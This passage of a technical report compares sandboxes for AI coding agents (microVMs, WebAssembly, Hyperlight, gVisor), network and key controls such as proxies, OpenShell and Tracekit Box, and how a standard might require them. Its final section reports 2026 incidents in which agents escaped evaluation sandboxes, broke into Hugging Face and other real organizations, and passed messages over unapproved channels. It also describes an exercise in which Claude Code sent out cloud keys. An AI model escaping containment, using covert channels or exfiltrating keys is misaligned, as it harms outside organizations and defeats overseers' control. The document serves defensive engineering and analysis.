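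SideKernel accepts some risk to avoid these problems. An agent can read, change or delete anything in the shared folder, and sharing a folder requires the host to handle file operations, which Firecracker's designers chose to avoid. The boundary could contain any Linux agent, but SideKernel's shared login, copied settings and image pasting work only with Claude Code. Its switch for cutting off the internet exempts only Claude's own service.

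Prasakis then checked whether five products had built-in features for 23 tasks, such as pasting an image or keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, and based both on the same survey complaints, so Docker's equal score is more notable. The tests covered neither speed nor resistance to attack, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

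### The price list in a microVM

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that runs each agent job in its own Firecracker microVM. An operator could use it to run convert.py, the price list script.

Before the microVM starts, the host copies the project folder to a disk image, leaving out files that look like login keys. It then attaches three disks to the microVM: that image, a read-only image with Linux and Python, and an empty disk for changes. When Python opens prices.csv, the guest kernel handles the system call, as the host kernel does for a container.

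If the file's contents are not yet in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests the relevant disk blocks from Firecracker. The host kernel then receives a request to read part of a disk image. That request doesn't include the name prices.csv, so the host kernel cannot allow that file and refuse a tax return on the same disk. The operator has to make that choice earlier, when selecting what to copy onto the disk.

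The microVM has no network card. The script's web request goes through a small relay in the guest and then over vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host. A proxy on the host checks the domain name against the operator's list, looks up the numeric address and makes the connection. The script saves the prices in euros in a new file, which goes on the disk for changes. When the job ends, the host extracts the changes as a patch and applies only the files that its rules allow.

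Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks pass on a machine with KVM, including one confirming that the microVM has no network card. The first version keeps Firecracker's default seccomp filter but does not use the jailer, one of the layers AWS has in Lambda, which also runs on Firecracker.

### WebAssembly from the ground up

WebAssembly is a format for programs compiled for a simple, imaginary processor. A runtime such as Wasmtime translates the program, called a module, into instructions for the real processor. Browser makers designed WebAssembly for web pages, and servers now use it too. A module is isolated because the format has no way to express some operations and because the runtime adds checks.

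A module's data is in linear memory, a single block of bytes numbered from zero. Before a module reads or writes n bytes at address a, the runtime has to ensure that a + n is no larger than the size of the block. If a module with 16 MiB of memory (16,777,216 bytes) tries to read address 20,000,000, the runtime stops it. Many runtimes avoid a separate check for each access by placing the block beside a large range of forbidden addresses, so that the processor detects out-of-bounds reads and writes.

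WebAssembly also controls where a program can jump. The module's instructions and return addresses are outside linear memory, so the module cannot overwrite them. A jump can lead only to marked points in the same function. To call a function chosen at run time, the program picks an entry from a table, and the runtime checks that the entry exists and has the expected argument types. The runtime verifies the other rules before the module starts.

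Bugs can still do damage inside a WebAssembly module. If a program written in C copies too much text into one variable, it may overwrite another variable in the same linear memory. WebAssembly prevents the program from overwriting the host's memory, but its results may still be wrong.

A WebAssembly module has no instruction for making a system call. To affect anything outside its own memory, it must call an import, a function that it lists by name and the operator's software must supply. A module with no imports can calculate and return a result, but it cannot open a file or even read the clock. It can still run forever, so operators need to limit how long it runs. The Wasmtime runtime can do this by counting the work a module does or by periodically checking whether its time is up. Fiasco and colleagues chose the periodic check because it slows programs less.

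### Named files and sockets

The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of imports for files, clocks, random numbers, network connections and similar services. The operator gives a module handles to particular folders instead of the whole file system. Each path the module opens is relative to one of those handles, and the runtime must refuse paths that lead outside the folder. Similarly, a module can use a socket (one end of a network connection) only if the operator's software provides it.

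To run convert.py, the operator needs a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Suppose the operator puts prices.csv in a separate folder by itself and provides a handle to that folder. When the script opens the file, the interpreter calls the WASI function for opening a path. The runtime checks the path, opens the file with an ordinary system call to the host kernel and returns a new handle. The script has no handle that would let it reach a tax return in another folder.

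For the exchange rate, the operator can supply a function that makes web requests to only one domain. The function receives the full web address, which is more than a kernel receives when a program opens a connection. Python's usual networking code works only if the interpreter build connects it to the supplied functions, so the operator may have to edit the script. If the operator supplies no network function, the request fails inside the module and the host's network code never runs.

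This control is more precise than a microVM's virtual disk because the runtime handles individual files and requests. However, containment also depends partly on the operator's code. A badly written function that fetched any address would give the script access to the whole network, even if the runtime worked perfectly.

### Why ordinary Linux tools do not run unchanged

Wasmtime can't run a Linux copy of Git, because that copy consists of instructions for a real processor and makes Linux system calls. A developer has to recompile Git's source code for WebAssembly, and parts of it may still fail because WASI lacks some Linux features. The most serious gap for a coding agent is that a WASI program has no standard way to start another program. An agent's shell tool is mainly used to start programs, and a software build may start hundreds of compilers and helpers.

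Code in interpreted languages is easier to move to WebAssembly. Microsoft's *Hyperlight Wasm* explains that developers can package Python, JavaScript or C# code with a WebAssembly build of the language's runtime. A short script that uses only standard features may need no changes. Scripts that use large data libraries are harder to move, because those libraries often include C code that developers must also compile for WebAssembly.

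AWS rejected language-runtime isolation for Lambda because customers could upload any Linux program. Coding agents have a similar need to run arbitrary programs. Prasakis lists 22 agent sandboxes, of which 11 use microVMs and one, Capsule, uses WebAssembly. Capsule does not provide the interactive shell that terminal-based coding agents need. Prasakis was looking for competitors to a microVM product, so the list probably overrepresents microVMs, but that would not explain why WebAssembly is so rare in it.

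WebAssembly suits agents whose tools are small and fixed in advance, such as a price-list converter or a date checker. The developer can compile each tool once and give it only the imports it needs.

### Trust in the runtime and compiler

In a microVM, the processor checks memory accesses against the hypervisor's tables, whatever instructions the guest runs. In WebAssembly, the module and the runtime usually share one process. The processor protects that process from others but does not separate the module from the runtime. The compiler has to separate them by producing machine code that keeps the module's memory accesses inside linear memory.

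Compilers rearrange code to make it faster, and a mistake in doing so could remove a necessary check or miscalculate an address. The compiled program could then read or change the runtime's memory, even though the original module obeyed every rule. The operator also has to trust the functions behind WASI, which run with the runtime's privileges. Agache and colleagues note that running several customers' programs in one process makes it harder to resist side-channel attacks such as Spectre, which exploits the way processors guess at upcoming instructions.

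MicroVMs do not remove side channels either. For servers shared by different customers, Agache and colleagues recommend turning off both simultaneous multithreading (which lets two programs share a processor core) and the merging of identical memory pages. AWS did both for Lambda. An operator whose microVMs all belong to one company may reasonably skip these steps to save money.

### Hyperlight

Microsoft's Hyperlight is a software library that runs small functions in virtual machines with no operating system or virtual devices. The guest has a block of memory and a processor, and communicates with the host only through function calls that the developer defines. Ordinary software cannot run there because the guest has no kernel for it to call.

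Hyperlight Wasm runs Wasmtime inside that virtual machine. Developers can then use any language that compiles to WebAssembly, and the host has a second boundary. If convert.py exploited a compiler mistake to escape its linear memory, it would still be in a virtual machine without a disk or a network card. It would need another flaw, in the hypervisor or the host's software, to go further.

The script's requests cross both boundaries through the supplied functions. When the script opens prices.csv, Wasmtime passes the request out of the virtual machine to a function on the host. If that function opens whatever file the script names, neither boundary protects the tax return. Microsoft planned to add some default WASI functions later, but shipped the first version without any, so each developer had to write their own. Two products based on Hyperlight could therefore give the same script very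 different access.

Microsoft puts Hyperlight's start-up time at one to two milliseconds, though it gave a figure of "low tens of milliseconds" in another post. In a stage demonstration, calls to a microVM that was already running averaged 0.9 ms, and Hyperlight reset the guest's memory after each call (Microsoft's *Hyperlight creating a 0.0009 second micro-VM execution time* (2025)). At that speed, an operator could use a fresh sandbox for every tool call without keeping spares, if the tool was small enough to run in it.

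### Start-up depends on the program

WebAssembly programs can start faster than Firecracker microVMs when they are small, but larger ones can lose that advantage. Fiasco and colleagues found that Wasmtime took 5.6 ms to prepare a function that only returned its input, 16.9 ms for one that drew a fractal, and 188 ms for one that applied filters to an image. Firecracker took between 94 and 96 ms from scratch for each of the three.

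The difference arose because Wasmtime compiled each module at startup, and the image function depended on a large library. The Firecracker images contained precompiled code. Wasmtime can save compiled code and reuse it, so an agent that calls the same tool repeatedly does not have to wait 188 ms each time. An agent that writes new code for every task benefits less, unless that code is a script for an interpreter that the operator has compiled in advance.

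Once running, the fractal function was 7% slower in Wasmtime than in Firecracker, and the image function was 47% slower. These are averages for small programs on one machine, but they show that fast start-up does not guarantee fast execution.

*Kirin* (2026) compares WebAssembly with Docker and reports that its slowest starts were about five times faster than Docker's. A lighter sandbox would save little processor time when starting a heavy runtime such as Node.js, which runs JavaScript. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) cites research in which starting such a runtime took much more processor time than starting the sandbox around it.

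### Four boundaries compared

The table below includes the container and gVisor results from the previous section. The start-up times come from different machines, and those for containers and gVisor include the time taken by Docker's management software, so small differences between columns are not meaningful.

| | Containers | gVisor | MicroVMs | WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the host | The kernel | The kernel, behind gVisor's own | The processor and the hypervisor | Usually one process with the runtime |
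| Interface to the host | More than 300 Linux system calls, minus about 44 that Docker blocks | Linux system calls to gVisor's kernel, which can make 84 different calls to the host | A few virtual devices; in 2020, Firecracker itself could make 24 system calls and 30 device commands | Only the functions that the operator supplies, possibly none |
| Start-up time | 572 ms | 684 ms | 94 ms, or 30 ms if already configured, with a unikernel | 6 to 188 ms, including compilation |
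| Compatibility with Linux software | Almost all | Most, including 87 of 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 | Almost all, unless it needs special hardware | Only software compiled for WebAssembly |
| What the operator must trust | Host kernel, container runtime, processor | gVisor's kernel, host kernel, processor | Hypervisor, VMM, host kernel, processor | Compiler, runtime, supplied functions, host kernel, processor |

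The options differ in how many of the parts in the last row must fail before code escapes. One serious flaw in the host kernel can be enough to escape a container. An attacker usually needs two flaws to escape gVisor, or Firecracker with its jailer. With WebAssembly, one compiler mistake may be enough to take over the runtime's process, and what stops the attacker next depends on whether the operator has put that process in another sandbox.

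Experts disagree on how to rank these isolation methods by strength. Anthropic's guide rates both gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" when set up correctly, and warns that virtual machines are not automatically more secure. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks gVisor below Kata because the host's operating system handles some of gVisor's system calls. That argument is incomplete, since a virtual machine's host process makes system calls too. Neither source tested the products against attackers or established how well they would contain a capable agent.

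Even if these methods could be reliably ranked by strength, the choice would still depend on the workload and the host machine. An agent that builds large programs needs a full Linux environment, which rules out WebAssembly. Wang and Zheng argue that the overhead of a container or microVM can be disproportionate for a Python script that runs for 50 ms. Many rented cloud servers cannot run KVM, which rules out Firecracker but not gVisor. On a Mac, Linux containers already need a virtual machine, and a microVM cannot run the Mac software that some developers want their agents to test.

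The number of sandboxes that fit on a server also matters. Segarra and colleagues built Nanvix, an operating system that gives each program its own virtual machine with a tiny kernel and sends file and network requests to another virtual machine shared by all of one customer's programs. When they replayed a record of real cloud traffic, Nanvix needed 20 to 100 times fewer servers than Firecracker or systems based on snapshots. But developers have to recompile their programs or use a supported language runtime, and programs from the same customer are less isolated from each other. A cloud company running millions of short jobs might accept these drawbacks, but a developer running one agent for an afternoon would gain almost nothing.

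A standard that required microVMs everywhere would exclude many rented servers on which gVisor works. The most important detail of a WebAssembly sandbox is the list of functions that the operator has supplied, and a standard that accepted any such sandbox would leave this out.

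## Controls on network, files and credentials

A sandbox can leak everything inside it even if its isolation boundary has no flaws. Suppose the exchange-rate service charges for its data, so convert.py needs an API key, a password that identifies a program to a service. An operator runs the script in a microVM with an ordinary network card, copies in the whole project folder and saves the key in a settings file. The script can send the user's tax return to any address on the internet, or give the key to someone who will use it at the operator's expense. It doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor to do either, because the operator supplied the files, the key and the connection.

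An agent might write a harmful script by mistake or because of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Operators can limit the harm by mounting only chosen files in the sandbox, sending all traffic through a proxy that applies a policy, and keeping real keys outside the sandbox.

### Choosing the files

For the price list, the operator can mount only prices.csv, read-only, and add an empty folder for the result. That protects the original prices as well as the tax return.

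A coding agent usually needs access to a whole project, and projects often accumulate keys. The healthcare organization in *Caging the Agents* audited its agents and found keys in start-up scripts, project folders and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. Ghosh's Tracekit Box leaves out files that look like login keys. It also searches the files it is about to copy for any key the operator has registered, and refuses a file that contains one.

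Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has three settings for a shared folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Anthropic warns that the software must follow symbolic links before checking a path, because a link inside a permitted folder can point to a location outside that folder.

### A proxy for every connection

A proxy can enforce a policy only on traffic that reaches it. Most programs have a setting for a proxy's address but can ignore it. The operator therefore has to remove every other route, as Tracekit Box does by giving its microVMs no network card.

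When convert.py requests the exchange rate from a listed domain, the proxy looks up the domain's IP address, checks it and connects to that same address. The lookup should happen outside the sandbox because a lookup also sends data out. The proxy checks the address because a harmless-looking domain name can point to an internal address. For instance, many cloud servers can get login keys from a metadata service at a fixed internal address.

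Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can normally read the domain name but not the request. To read the request, the proxy presents its own certificate to the script, decrypts the traffic, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real service. The operator must first configure the sandbox to trust that certificate. The proxy can then distinguish a request for today's rate from a request to change the account's settings, even though both go to the same domain. One drawback is that the proxy becomes part of the trusted computing base, because it decrypts everything the agent sends. Another is that programs that accept only the service's own certificate stop working.

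### Keeping the keys outside

Once a proxy can read requests, the sandbox no longer needs to hold the key. The operator puts a placeholder where convert.py expects the key. The placeholder is a meaningless string of characters, so it is worthless to anyone who steals it. When the script sends a request containing the placeholder, the proxy checks the destination, swaps in the real key and forwards the request.

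The healthcare deployment used a variation on this, in which a second container beside each agent held all the keys. The agent sent its requests there without a key, and the second container added the right one. It also limited the destinations, the number of requests and the amount of data in each.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested key separation in a product sold by their employer, Corvic AI. Python code in a sandbox could name a service but had no key for it. A request to GitHub succeeded, although the researchers found no key in the sandbox's environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request that the code prepared. They also contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive, and none received a key.

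Kenney and colleagues report that all 16 of the vendor's security checks had the expected result. No key leaked, but one connection returned no data because the product put the key in a request header and the service expected it in the web address. The checks are enough to show that the mechanism works in ordinary use. They are weak evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker, and they did not cover redirects, where a service sends a request on to another address.

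Key separation prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. Whoever controls the agent can keep sending requests through the proxy for as long as the sandbox runs, and the proxy will add the key to every request its policy permits.

### NVIDIA OpenShell

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, combines controls on network, files and credentials. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a gateway, a supervisor, a broker and a compute driver.

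The operator works with the gateway, which stores policies and keys and manages the sandboxes. For each new sandbox, the compute driver places the agent and a supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers, and blocks every network route out of the agent's environment except a channel to the supervisor. The broker, a small process without special privileges, runs beside the agent. It starts the agent, restricts its file access with Landlock and catches its network calls with seccomp. (NVIDIA calls this process "the sandbox", which is easy to confuse with the environment around it.) The supervisor makes the policy decisions from outside the agent's environment, so an agent that took over the broker could not approve its own requests.

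NVIDIA's *Architecture* lists the steps of a network request. When convert.py tries to reach the exchange-rate service, the broker catches the call and identifies the calling program from the kernel's records. It passes the request to the supervisor, which compares the destination and the program with the policy. If both match, the supervisor adds the key, opens the connection itself and relays the traffic. The calling program here is the Python interpreter, so a rule that lets convert.py connect also covers every other Python script the agent writes. If the channel to the supervisor breaks, the broker freezes the agent.

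The compute driver can build the boundary with Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or virtual machines. In each case, the same supervisor program, rather than the boundary, determines whether a request is allowed. A company can therefore keep its network policy when it changes its agent framework or isolation technology, and a standard could cover isolation and network policy in separate parts.

OpenShell refuses all outside connections except those the operator has listed, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, which warns that "each allowed endpoint is a potential data exfiltration path". The operator can also write rules for individual requests, which let the supervisor allow a read but block a write through the same service. Unless the operator turns on enforcement, OpenShell only logs violations of these rules and still forwards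 the requests.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which uses OpenShell, has a "Personal" setting that permits connections to any public website. NVIDIA states that an agent with this setting can send out the user's files without an approval prompt. A buyer who knows only that an agent runs in OpenShell therefore knows very little about what the agent can reach.

OpenShell includes a tool that uses formal logic to check proposed policy changes. If a change would let a key be sent to a new domain, for example, the tool flags it and a person has to review it. The tool calculates what a policy permits, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the agent needs that access.

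In an ordinary installation, the host's software isolates the supervisor from the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues instead put the two in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host. The supervisor could then keep enforcing its policy after an agent had taken over the kernel of its own virtual machine. They ran 12 tasks six times each, and the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds with this setup. They used a development board that imitates the necessary processor features, because no commercial chip had them yet. NVIDIA is moving enforcement onto separate hardware.

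### Tracekit Box

Tracekit Box adds a signer to the microVM and proxy described earlier. The signer is a separate program on the host that allows or refuses each command the operator starts, each outside connection and each changed file. It also signs a record of every decision, so anyone can later detect whether the record was altered. If the signer stops responding, nothing more can leave the microVM.

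If convert.py contacts a domain that is not on the list, the proxy holds the connection for up to two minutes while a person on the host decides. The proxy adds a key only for exact domain names and only in one chosen header, so a service that expects its key in the web address would reject the request, as happened to Kenney and colleagues.

The table shows how the two systems handle different requests from convert.py when the operator has listed only the exchange-rate service.

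| What convert.py tries | OpenShell | Tracekit Box |
|---|---|---|
| Get today's rate | Allows it if the policy also lists Python, and adds the key | Allows it and adds the key |
| Contact an unlisted website | Refuses it and shows the request to the operator | Holds it for a person, then refuses it if nobody approves |
| Contact the cloud's metadata service | Always refuses it | Always refuses it |
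| Change settings in the exchange-rate account | Allows it unless the operator has written a rule and turned on enforcement | Allows it |

As the last request shows, Tracekit Box controls which services an agent can contact but not what the agent sends them. This is its main limit, which Ghosh sums up as "who, not what". Some permitted services also fetch pages from other sites on request, so they can pass data to sites that the operator never listed.

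Ghosh's sandbox keeps keys outside while still letting the agent use them. Ghosh wrote in October 2026 that he or she knew of no other agent sandbox that did this, but NVIDIA's current documentation describes the same feature in OpenShell. The signed record and the file-by-file return of changes are more distinctive. Ghosh tested each control with scripts, but nobody has yet published a study of a capable agent trying to escape.

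### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic has built a different kind of sandbox for each of three products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The files last for one session, and the code cannot reach the user's computer. This keeps the possible damage small but also rules out most work on the user's own projects.

Claude Code needs access to those projects, so it runs on the user's computer in the process sandbox described earlier and asks the user before going beyond the sandbox's limits. Anthropic considered this acceptable because most users are developers who can read a shell command.

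Users of Claude Cowork often cannot judge whether an agent's actions are safe, so Anthropic runs Claude Cowork in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with limits that do not depend on the user's judgment. From the host, the virtual machine contains only the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder. The user's login keys stay in the computer's key store. The virtual machine gets a temporary token with fewer permissions, which Anthropic can cancel without logging the user out.

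At first, Anthropic's Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent framework outside, and only the code that the agent executes still runs inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine no longer restricts those servers, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

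### Approved domains and custom-built parts

Cowork's network allowlist was meant to let the user's files go only to services the product needs. The list had to include Anthropic's own service, and an outside party reported that files could leave through it and end up in someone else's account. The virtual machine worked as intended, but the proxy checked a request's destination and did not check whose account it used. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own token.

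Anthropic's engineers concluded that approving a domain grants access to every function available there. If the exchange-rate service also lets customers store files or email reports, an operator who approves its domain lets convert.py do both. Rules for individual requests can narrow this access, but someone has to know what the service offers and update the rules when the service changes.

The engineers also noticed that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors had been dependable across the three products, while the proxy that Anthropic wrote itself had not. Established components have had serious flaws too, but far more people have attacked and repaired them. Ghosh had a similar experience with Tracekit Box, where automated tests with malformed input found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy. All nine have since been fixed. A standard focused on the isolation boundary would mostly address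 the part that has been most reliable.

Strong isolation can also interfere with a customer's own security. Many companies install software that monitors the programs on every employee's computer. This software detected the virtual machine of Anthropic's Cowork as a single process and could not monitor the activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that these do not replace live monitoring.

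### Permitted actions that do not suit the task

None of these controls resolves Aravind's objection that the lower layers cannot detect whether a permitted action suits the task. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls system-call enforcement "semantically blind" because a file write is identical at the kernel level whether it came from sound reasoning or planted instructions. Abdollahi and colleagues likewise state that their design does not guarantee protection against the misuse of authorized services.

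Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. An agent may need to read a list of customer discounts and to contact the exchange-rate service, but it should never send the discounts to the service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, analyzes eleven attacks on agents, all of which involved data going somewhere it shouldn't have. Operating systems can label sensitive data and track where it goes. This is much harder with an agent, because the model mixes everything it reads and its output doesn't show which parts came from where.

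Anthropic replies that containment does not have to recognize a bad action if it limits the damage any action can do. Checking an agent's actions against the user's request can also miss an attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code what looked like a routine task. The task included sending cloud login keys to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The colleague had typed the request, so this check would have found nothing wrong. Limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the transfer.

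A simple clean-up tests both positions. Suppose the user asks the agent to tidy the project folder, and it deletes every .tmp file, including the supplier discounts, which the user had carelessly saved under a .tmp name. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* uses almost the same request to argue that the request's safety depends on how the user works, which a list of forbidden system calls cannot express. Aravind describes a similar clean-up that removes files the developer wanted to keep.

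Claude Code's sandbox would permit the deletion, since the agent can write in the project folder. Cowork's setting against deletion would prevent it, but would also prevent the clean-up the user wanted. In Tracekit Box, the agent would delete the file only from a copy of the project, and the user could see the deletion in the list of changes before accepting them. None of the three would have detected the mistake. But the loss could not spread beyond the folder, and a backup would repair it, so the reply is strong in this case.

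Containment works much less well if the agent also publishes the new prices in the company's online shop. The operator has to permit access to the shop's service and provide a key that can change prices. If the agent multiplies by the exchange rate when it should have divided, the proxy adds the key to a permitted request, and customers start ordering at the wrong prices. The isolation boundary does not prevent this, and restoring the project folder does not cancel the orders. Only the shop's restrictions on that key limit the damage.

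Kenney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they scored threats from 1 to 25 before and after moving keys out of the sandbox. Their score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are judgments rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound because moving a key does not change what it can do. They recommend separate keys for reading and writing, and human approval for actions such as deletions, transfers and publication. The shop could issue a key for saving draft prices and have an employee publish them.

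Software can also try to judge whether an action suits the task. Claude Code's automatic mode uses a model to review commands, and Anthropic reports that it stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. This is useful inside a sandbox but would be a poor replacement for one, because about one in six overreaching actions still gets through.

*AgentKernel* describes a way to combine the two approaches. Software above the kernel examines the purpose of a tool call and where its inputs came from, then produces a list of what the tool may access. The kernel enforces that list from the moment the tool starts. This would suit convert.py, which needs one file, one website and one place to save its result. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that existing kernel controls require rules written in advance and return errors that confuse agents, which makes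 them a poor fit for this method.

Producing the right list from an ordinary request is harder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research question, because a perfectly enforced policy may still not match what the user meant. For example, someone who asks for a clean-up rarely says which files to keep.

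## What the containment failures of 2026 show

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents had acted against outside organizations during tests. OpenAI's agents broke through controls meant to keep them off the internet. In the other cases, the testers had given the agents internet access from the start, either by mistake or on purpose.

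All the tests were cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computers. The agent gets a target, such as a simulated network, and instructions to break into it. Testers often turn off the filters that normally block such work, to measure the most the model can do. Some tasks turn out to be impossible, which encourages agents to look for another way. The incidents can therefore show which parts of containment fail, but not how often containment fails in ordinary deployments.

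OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models taking the same evaluation attacked the surrounding infrastructure less often, by a factor of up to 100 or more, when they ran in ChatGPT's framework with its standing instructions. This is good evidence that a framework can make an attack less likely, but the framework does not limit what an attack can reach.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

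OpenAI ran its agents in containers inside virtual machines. It intended to block their access to the internet and, in most runs, to each other. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them contact a package service, an internal server that fetches software from public sources.

The most important failure was in the package service, which had its own internet connection and several previously unknown flaws. Agents got out through it. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were on the internet on 8 July and inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July.

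The isolation boundary failed too. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine beneath their sandbox. One then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It got out only through the package service, which other agents had been using since the day before. That route would have been available even if the isolation boundary had held. On 19 July, agents also broke out of a container belonging to the package service itself, because the host's Linux kernel still had a recently published flaw.

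Many workloads shared one login for the package service, and agents used it to leave messages for each other. OpenAI withdrew the shared login in early July, but the agents soon found another way to exchange messages through the same service. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 separately sandboxed agents that used an unapproved channel between 7 and 13 July.

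IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

Signs had appeared much earlier. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the package service, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. When the service broke down in early July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

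OpenAI has since moved all workloads in that environment to microVMs and removed the package service from it. High-risk code must now run behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Anthropic's evaluation review

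OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, across three incidents, Claude broke into the systems of real organizations.

An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the environments. They were supposed to have no internet connection, and Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that they had none. A misconfiguration that neither company had noticed had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to defeat any component to get out.

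The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them all on 24 July, one day after it started looking. The two affected organizations it could reach had not noticed anything. The search had missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident that had gone undetected since January. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

In six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude broke into something. This isn't the containment failure rate, even for Anthropic's own tests, because it leaves out any runs in which the connection was open but Claude didn't use it.

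Irregular's other customers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reported that a misconfigured Irregular test had let its models onto the internet, where one broke into a real website. Irregular told OpenAI about this on 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular of its own cases.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. It now has software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test as they happen, and it has moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation. It has also asked outside testers of its unreleased models to seal their sandboxes by default, keep keys out of them and check the configuration before every evaluation.

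Anthropic then reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes. It found several misconfigurations that models had exploited, but no case in which a model broke through the sandbox. That fits its experience with its products, where the established isolation software held up better than the parts built around it.

### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI meant to isolate the agents only from its own systems. It used virtual machines to separate them from the rest of its network, but gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* states that no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines.

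In 10 of 122 runs, however, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the internet, some aimed at real people. The prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. By the categories in AISI's toolkit, host isolation held, but there was very little network isolation to test.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff had stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases this was because people outside the institute were alert, not because a technical barrier prevented it.

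AISI's other evaluations already had detailed network controls, and it is now adding them to this type of test. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. Testers will have to justify internet access each time instead of getting it by default.

### An off-the-shelf virtual machine

In an August 2026 test, a cyber-capable model escaped from an off-the-shelf virtual machine. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) relays the conclusion that such a machine exposes too much code to attack. A standard that required "a virtual machine" would have accepted this one, so naming a technology does not guarantee a particular strength of containment.

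One reply is that virtual machines are still a sound basis, and that the remedy is to fix their flaws and shrink the exposed interface. Readers' comments under Schneier's post offer some evidence for this. One reports that a maintainer of QEMU, the larger program that Firecracker replaces, traced a flaw to a feature needed only for long-obsolete versions of Windows. The maintainer linked to a fix and suggested retiring the feature. Another quotes the tester, who also tried the model against Firecracker. The model froze the machine but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time.

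This single test cannot rank the two products reliably, but the reply is still persuasive about what engineers should do. It also makes a standard harder to word, because QEMU and Firecracker both provide virtual machines. A useful requirement would have to limit the devices a sandbox exposes, set a deadline for installing security fixes, and include regular retesting, since a boundary that stopped this year's models may not stop next year's. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will be enough as agents become more capable.

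### Would a standard have helped?

| What failed | Where | What a standard could require |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation boundary | OpenAI's sandboxes and package service; the August virtual machine | Few exposed devices, prompt security fixes, repeated testing |
| Egress component | OpenAI's package service | Limits on every service that a sandbox can reach |
| Credentials | OpenAI's shared login | A separate login for each sandbox |
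| Monitoring | OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and AISI | Alerts during the run, and someone with a duty to stop it |
| No effective boundary: connection left open by mistake | Irregular's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | A connection test before each evaluation |
| No effective boundary: connection granted on purpose | AISI | A stated reason for access and a list of permitted destinations |

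Only the first two rows involve agents that crossed a boundary. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points out that OpenAI's report leaves open which standards the industry should adopt. The earlier conformance test, in which convert.py tries to contact an unlisted address, is one way to approach that question.

Irregular's environments would have failed this test within seconds. Of the 2026 incidents, this one is the clearest argument for a standard, because one outside tester may serve several AI companies and a shared requirement to run the test could have protected all of them.

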